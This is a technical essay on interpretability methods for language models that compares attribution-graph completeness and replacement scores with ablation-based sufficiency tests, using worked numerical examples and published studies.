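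The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows with path length. For transcoders with 10 million features in total, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders, and 0.78 and 0.37 with per-layer ones. A rough calculation accounts for most of this. If features and tokens supplied a share c of every node's input, a path of n steps would keep cⁿ of its strength free of errors. On the analogy prompt mentioned earlier, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones, which gives estimated replacement scores of 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, and 0.78^3.7, or 0.40.

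Graph completeness measures how much of the nodes' input the transcoder accounts for. Unlike the completeness measured by ablation tests, it involves no intervention, so it can't reveal a route that the model would use if another one failed. The shared name can also cause mistakes. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for the complement score, on which a perfect circuit gets 0, so a score of 0.9 would be very poor for a circuit on their test but good for an attribution graph.

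Both scores count nodes pruned from a graph as errors. Ameisen and colleagues show this effect on a graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which their 18-layer model completes with "SG".

| Pruning threshold | Graph completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

The smallest graph has about a ninth of the largest one's nodes and two-thirds of its completeness, so a few nodes have most of the influence. The table doesn't show whether the model could still produce "SG" from those 27 nodes.

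Open tools now report higher values. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its example graph, for GPT-2 completing 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. The models and transcoders differ from Anthropic's, so the higher values don't show that the graphs explain more. The scores are also defined differently in some papers. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions from the website Neuronpedia that give credit only for features someone has put into a labelled group, so a graph's score also depends on how much of it has been labelled.

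### When a graph score equals an ablation score

Circuit researchers compare a run of the intact model with a run in which they ablate part of it. Attribution divides up the influence within a single run, and the graph scores measure the share that goes to tokens and features. These measurements are different, but they give the same number under some conditions.

Suppose that every edge weight is positive, every feature's activation is proportional to its input, and the attention patterns and normalisation stay frozen. Now set the error nodes and the pruned features to zero, and let r(t) be the fraction of its original activation that node t keeps. Tokens keep everything, so their r is 1, while the zeroed nodes have an r of 0. For any other node,

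r(t) = Σ A(t,s) × r(s)

where A(t,s) is the share of t's input that came from s. Working back from the output, this adds up the strength of every path that starts at a token and avoids the zeroed nodes. The fraction of the output that survives is therefore exactly the graph replacement score.

Real graphs have negative weights and features with thresholds, and experimenters often hold the error nodes fixed instead of zeroing them. Any of these can make the two scores differ.

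### Features that oppose each other

Suppose an output receives +10 from feature p, −7 from feature q and +1 from an error node, so the logit difference is 4. Tokens supply all the input to p and q. The unsigned weights total 18, and the features supply 17 of that, so the replacement score is 17/18, or 0.94. Pruning q lowers the score to 10/18, or 0.56. Now suppose q contributes +7 instead. In the table, the error node keeps its recorded value, and the last column divides the output without q by the original output.

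| Contribution of q | Original output | Replacement score with q | Replacement score after pruning q | Output without q | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 11 | 275% |
| +7 | 18 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 11 | 61% |

The graph scores are the same in both rows because the program discards signs before calculating them, but the ablation results are very different. In the first row, removing a feature that opposes the answer nearly triples the logit difference, while in the second, removing a feature that supports the answer leaves 61% of it. If we also zero the error node, the first row gives 250% and the second gives 10/18, or 56%, which matches the replacement score as the derivation requires.

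Default pruning could easily produce the first row. If a single token feeds both features, the token and p together have 77% of the influence, and adding q would bring the total to 97%. A program that stops adding nodes before the total exceeds 80% removes q.

If the program instead set negative weights to zero, the replacement score would be 10/11, or 0.91, with or without q in the graph, so the score would not show that pruning q had changed anything.

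Keeping the signs works better in this example. As shares of the output, p supplies 250%, q supplies −175% and the error node supplies 25%. Without q, the remaining shares total 275%, which is the ablation result. But signed shares become very large when opposing contributions almost cancel.

The shares that Mazur and colleagues report for their image-generator graphs are signed in this way. Over 86 graphs, pruning removed a net 5% of the target's explained input on average. This loss is small, but it could hide the removal of large edges of opposite sign that cancel out. It also covers only the edges that run directly into the target.

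Some evidence suggests that unsigned rankings cause problems in practice. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) builds circuits for the two-names task by ranking edges on the absolute size of their estimated effects. Several circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges had negative sufficiency scores, meaning they did worse than the fully corrupted baseline. The paper suggests that the ranking had included edges that work against the answer.

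Signs may be only part of the explanation, because some of the chosen edges probably didn't connect to anything. Rebuilding the circuits with a method that keeps edges connected raised the area under the score-versus-size curve by 0.81. Disconnected edges should be less of a problem in attribution graphs, where a node has influence only through paths to the output.

### Error nodes that carry the answer

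Now suppose a feature supplies 1 unit of a logit difference of 4, and an error node supplies the other 3.

| What the experimenter does | Output | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the feature and holds the error | 4 | 100% |
| Keeps the feature and zeroes the error | 1 | 25% |
| Zeroes the feature and holds the error | 3 | 75% |

The replacement score is 0.25, the same as the recovery when the error is zeroed. When the error is held fixed, the graph appears perfectly sufficient, even though three-quarters of the output would remain without the graph's only feature. The graph score is therefore a better guide here than the lenient ablation test, which is misleading.

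Some real graphs have an extreme form of this problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal features came from. A sufficiency test that held those errors fixed could still have reproduced the refusal.

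An error can also lower a graph score without affecting the model's behaviour much. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. This gave a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, although the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting behaviour.

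Yet in attribution graphs for 30 prompts, the neurons had lower replacement scores than transcoders from Gemma Scope, a set released by Google DeepMind. The neurons did better on the behavioural test, so the two measures disagree. Without the trained correction, however, the neurons did worse on KL too. If the graphs used uncorrected neurons, the disagreement is less serious, because the two results come from different replacement models.

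### How well influence predicts single ablations

The best evidence for graph scores is that influence, the quantity they are built from, predicts the effect of removing a single feature. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the ablated model's output and the original's. They compared these effects, on logarithmic scales, with three possible predictors. Influence had the highest correlation, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output, and then the feature's activation. Indirect paths therefore contain useful information about which features matter.

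They also tested whether influence predicts the effect of one feature on another. They ablated each source feature over a range of three layers, starting with its own, and recorded the change in later features as a fraction of their original activations. The rank correlation between influence and this change averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. Few pairs of features had large influence but no effect, or a large effect but little influence.

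This result is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the experiment held attention patterns at their original values, as the graph does, and used constrained patching. Ameisen and colleagues explain that such an intervention will almost always confirm a direct edge between features, and is certain to if it ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input. The informative cases are indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second and the second changes a third, but the 0.72 covers both direct and indirect effects.

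Mazur and colleagues ran a harder version of the test by ablating features in the original image generator, where attention patterns can change in response. For each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated each one and measured the change in the other 29. Over 30 graphs, the average rank correlation between influence and measured change was 0.66 when the program traced the inputs of up to 500 features per graph, and 0.69 when it traced up to 1,500. The larger limit roughly doubled the size of the pruned graphs, from 317 nodes to 652.

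The similar figures from a very different model make it more likely that influence is a useful guide to the effects of single ablations. But the 30 graphs came from the researchers' own case studies and might not be typical.

### Why joint ablations can still disagree

Good predictions for single features don't imply good predictions for a whole pruned graph. The example with p and q shows this without any complicated interactions. Removing p changes the output by 10 and removing q changes it by 7. These sizes are exactly proportional to the features' influence, so the two would correlate perfectly, but the graph without q recovers 275% of the output. Neither KL divergence nor the absolute change in a feature shows whether an ablation helped or hurt, so the experiments described above don't test the signs that graph scores discard.

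Thresholds cause a separate problem. Anthropic's features pass their input through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise output zero. Suppose a feature receives 1 unit from each of ten others, has a threshold of 8.5, and is the only feature that feeds the output. Removing any one input lowers its activation from 10 to 9, which matches the edge weights. Removing two lowers its input to 8, which is below the threshold, so its activation falls to zero instead of 8, and the output falls to zero too. If tokens supply everything else, a graph that omits two of the ten inputs has a replacement score of 0.8 and a sufficiency score of 0.

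Default pruning omits about nine in ten nodes, so ablating the omitted nodes together can push many features across their thresholds at once. Redundancy can make a feature look unimportant when it is ablated alone. Chen and colleagues found that most transcoder features had no effect when ablated individually, though many mattered together. A backup that is inactive on the prompt can also take over after an ablation, and no graph of active features will include it.

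A rank correlation is also a weaker standard than a sufficiency score. If every predicted effect were twice the true one, the rank correlation would still be perfect, but the predicted output after removing 50 features could be far off. The local replacement model is worst at predicting the sizes of effects, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that its frozen normalisation is partly responsible.

### Studies that report both kinds of result

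Nobody appears to have published both a graph score and a joint ablation score for the same pruned attribution graph. The closest study is *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026). The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a model's average activation over a whole turn of conversation, so that a graph has one node per feature for each turn instead of each token. They compared these features with per-token features and with a nested type trained to represent both the turn and token levels.

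Researchers calculated both graph scores for 300 conversations with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and tested the 40 strongest edges between layers. To test an edge, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn, then measured the change in the target feature's input. The change almost always had the same sign as the edge. But as conversations lengthened from two turns to six, both graph scores rose while the correlations between edge weights and measured effects fell.

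The three feature types also ranked differently on the graph scores and the interventions. Nested features had the highest graph scores, followed by per-token and then turn-averaged features. Per-token features had the highest rank correlation with the interventions, but nested features had the highest linear correlation, so which of those two types did better on the interventions depends on the correlation used.

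Der and colleagues attribute the falling correlations to interactions that accumulate in longer conversations and are missing from the edge weights. The study's design may also have contributed. Each edge weight is multiplied by the source feature's activation and averaged over the tokens in its turn, whereas the intervention, as they describe it, uses the same strength for every feature and acts on all the tokens at once. So edge weights and intervention effects would not correlate perfectly even in a linear model, and the mismatch may grow in longer conversations, which have more turns of unequal length. The study also gives no evidence about whether a pruned graph is sufficient, because it tests individual edges by adding activity.

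In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of transcoders, too, better graph scores didn't come with better predictions of how the model responds to interventions. Graph scores improved with more features, and improved even more with cross-layer transcoders instead of per-layer ones. But when they perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the largest cross-layer transcoders matched the direction of the original's response slightly less well than smaller ones. Per-layer transcoders matched it about as well as cross-layer ones, despite their much lower replacement scores.

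### Reading the two together

A researcher can calculate graph scores for any prompt without finding a matched prompt or choosing a replacement value, apart from the zero already built into each edge weight. The scores stay between 0 and 1, and they identify the nodes where unexplained input enters. Ameisen and colleagues, who calculated them for 260 prompts, call them a "useful guide" for improving transcoders and finding prompts that the method handles badly, but say they don't treat them as fundamental quantities to optimise. Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

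Ablation tests change the model itself, so they can expose opposing features, thresholds and backups. But the changes may put the model in a state it would never otherwise reach, and a failed test may reflect that state instead of a fault in the graph. The result also depends on the ablation baseline.

The table shows how to read the main combinations. The sufficiency scores come from running the pruned graph in the local replacement model with the features removed by pruning set to zero.

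| Graph replacement score | Sufficiency, errors held | Sufficiency, errors zeroed | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near 1 | Near 1 | Good support for the graph, if random graphs of the same size fail |
| High | Near 0 | Near 0 | Lost inputs have switched off important features, so the edge weights don't predict this ablation |
| Any | Well above 1 | Well above 1 | Pruning has removed features that oppose the answer |
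| Low | Near 1 | Near 0 | The errors carry much of the answer, which counts strongly against the graph as an explanation |
| Low | Near 1 | Near 1 | The missing inputs cancel out or don't affect this metric, so the graph may support a narrow claim |

A pass in the first row still needs to be confirmed in the original model, where attention patterns and normalisation can change. A result in the second row isn't enough to reject the graph, because a less drastic replacement value might keep the important features active. The last row needs a measure of the whole output distribution, such as KL divergence.

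A researcher could start with the four acronym graphs in the pruning table, running each one with its pruned features set to zero, once with the errors held fixed and once without, and recording the logit of "SG" each time. If sufficiency fell steadily as graph completeness dropped from 0.87 to 0.58, then completeness, which is easier to compute, would be a reasonable substitute for the sufficiency test on prompts like this. If sufficiency varied erratically or rose above 1, the completeness scores would be weak evidence of whether the smaller graphs can produce the answer.
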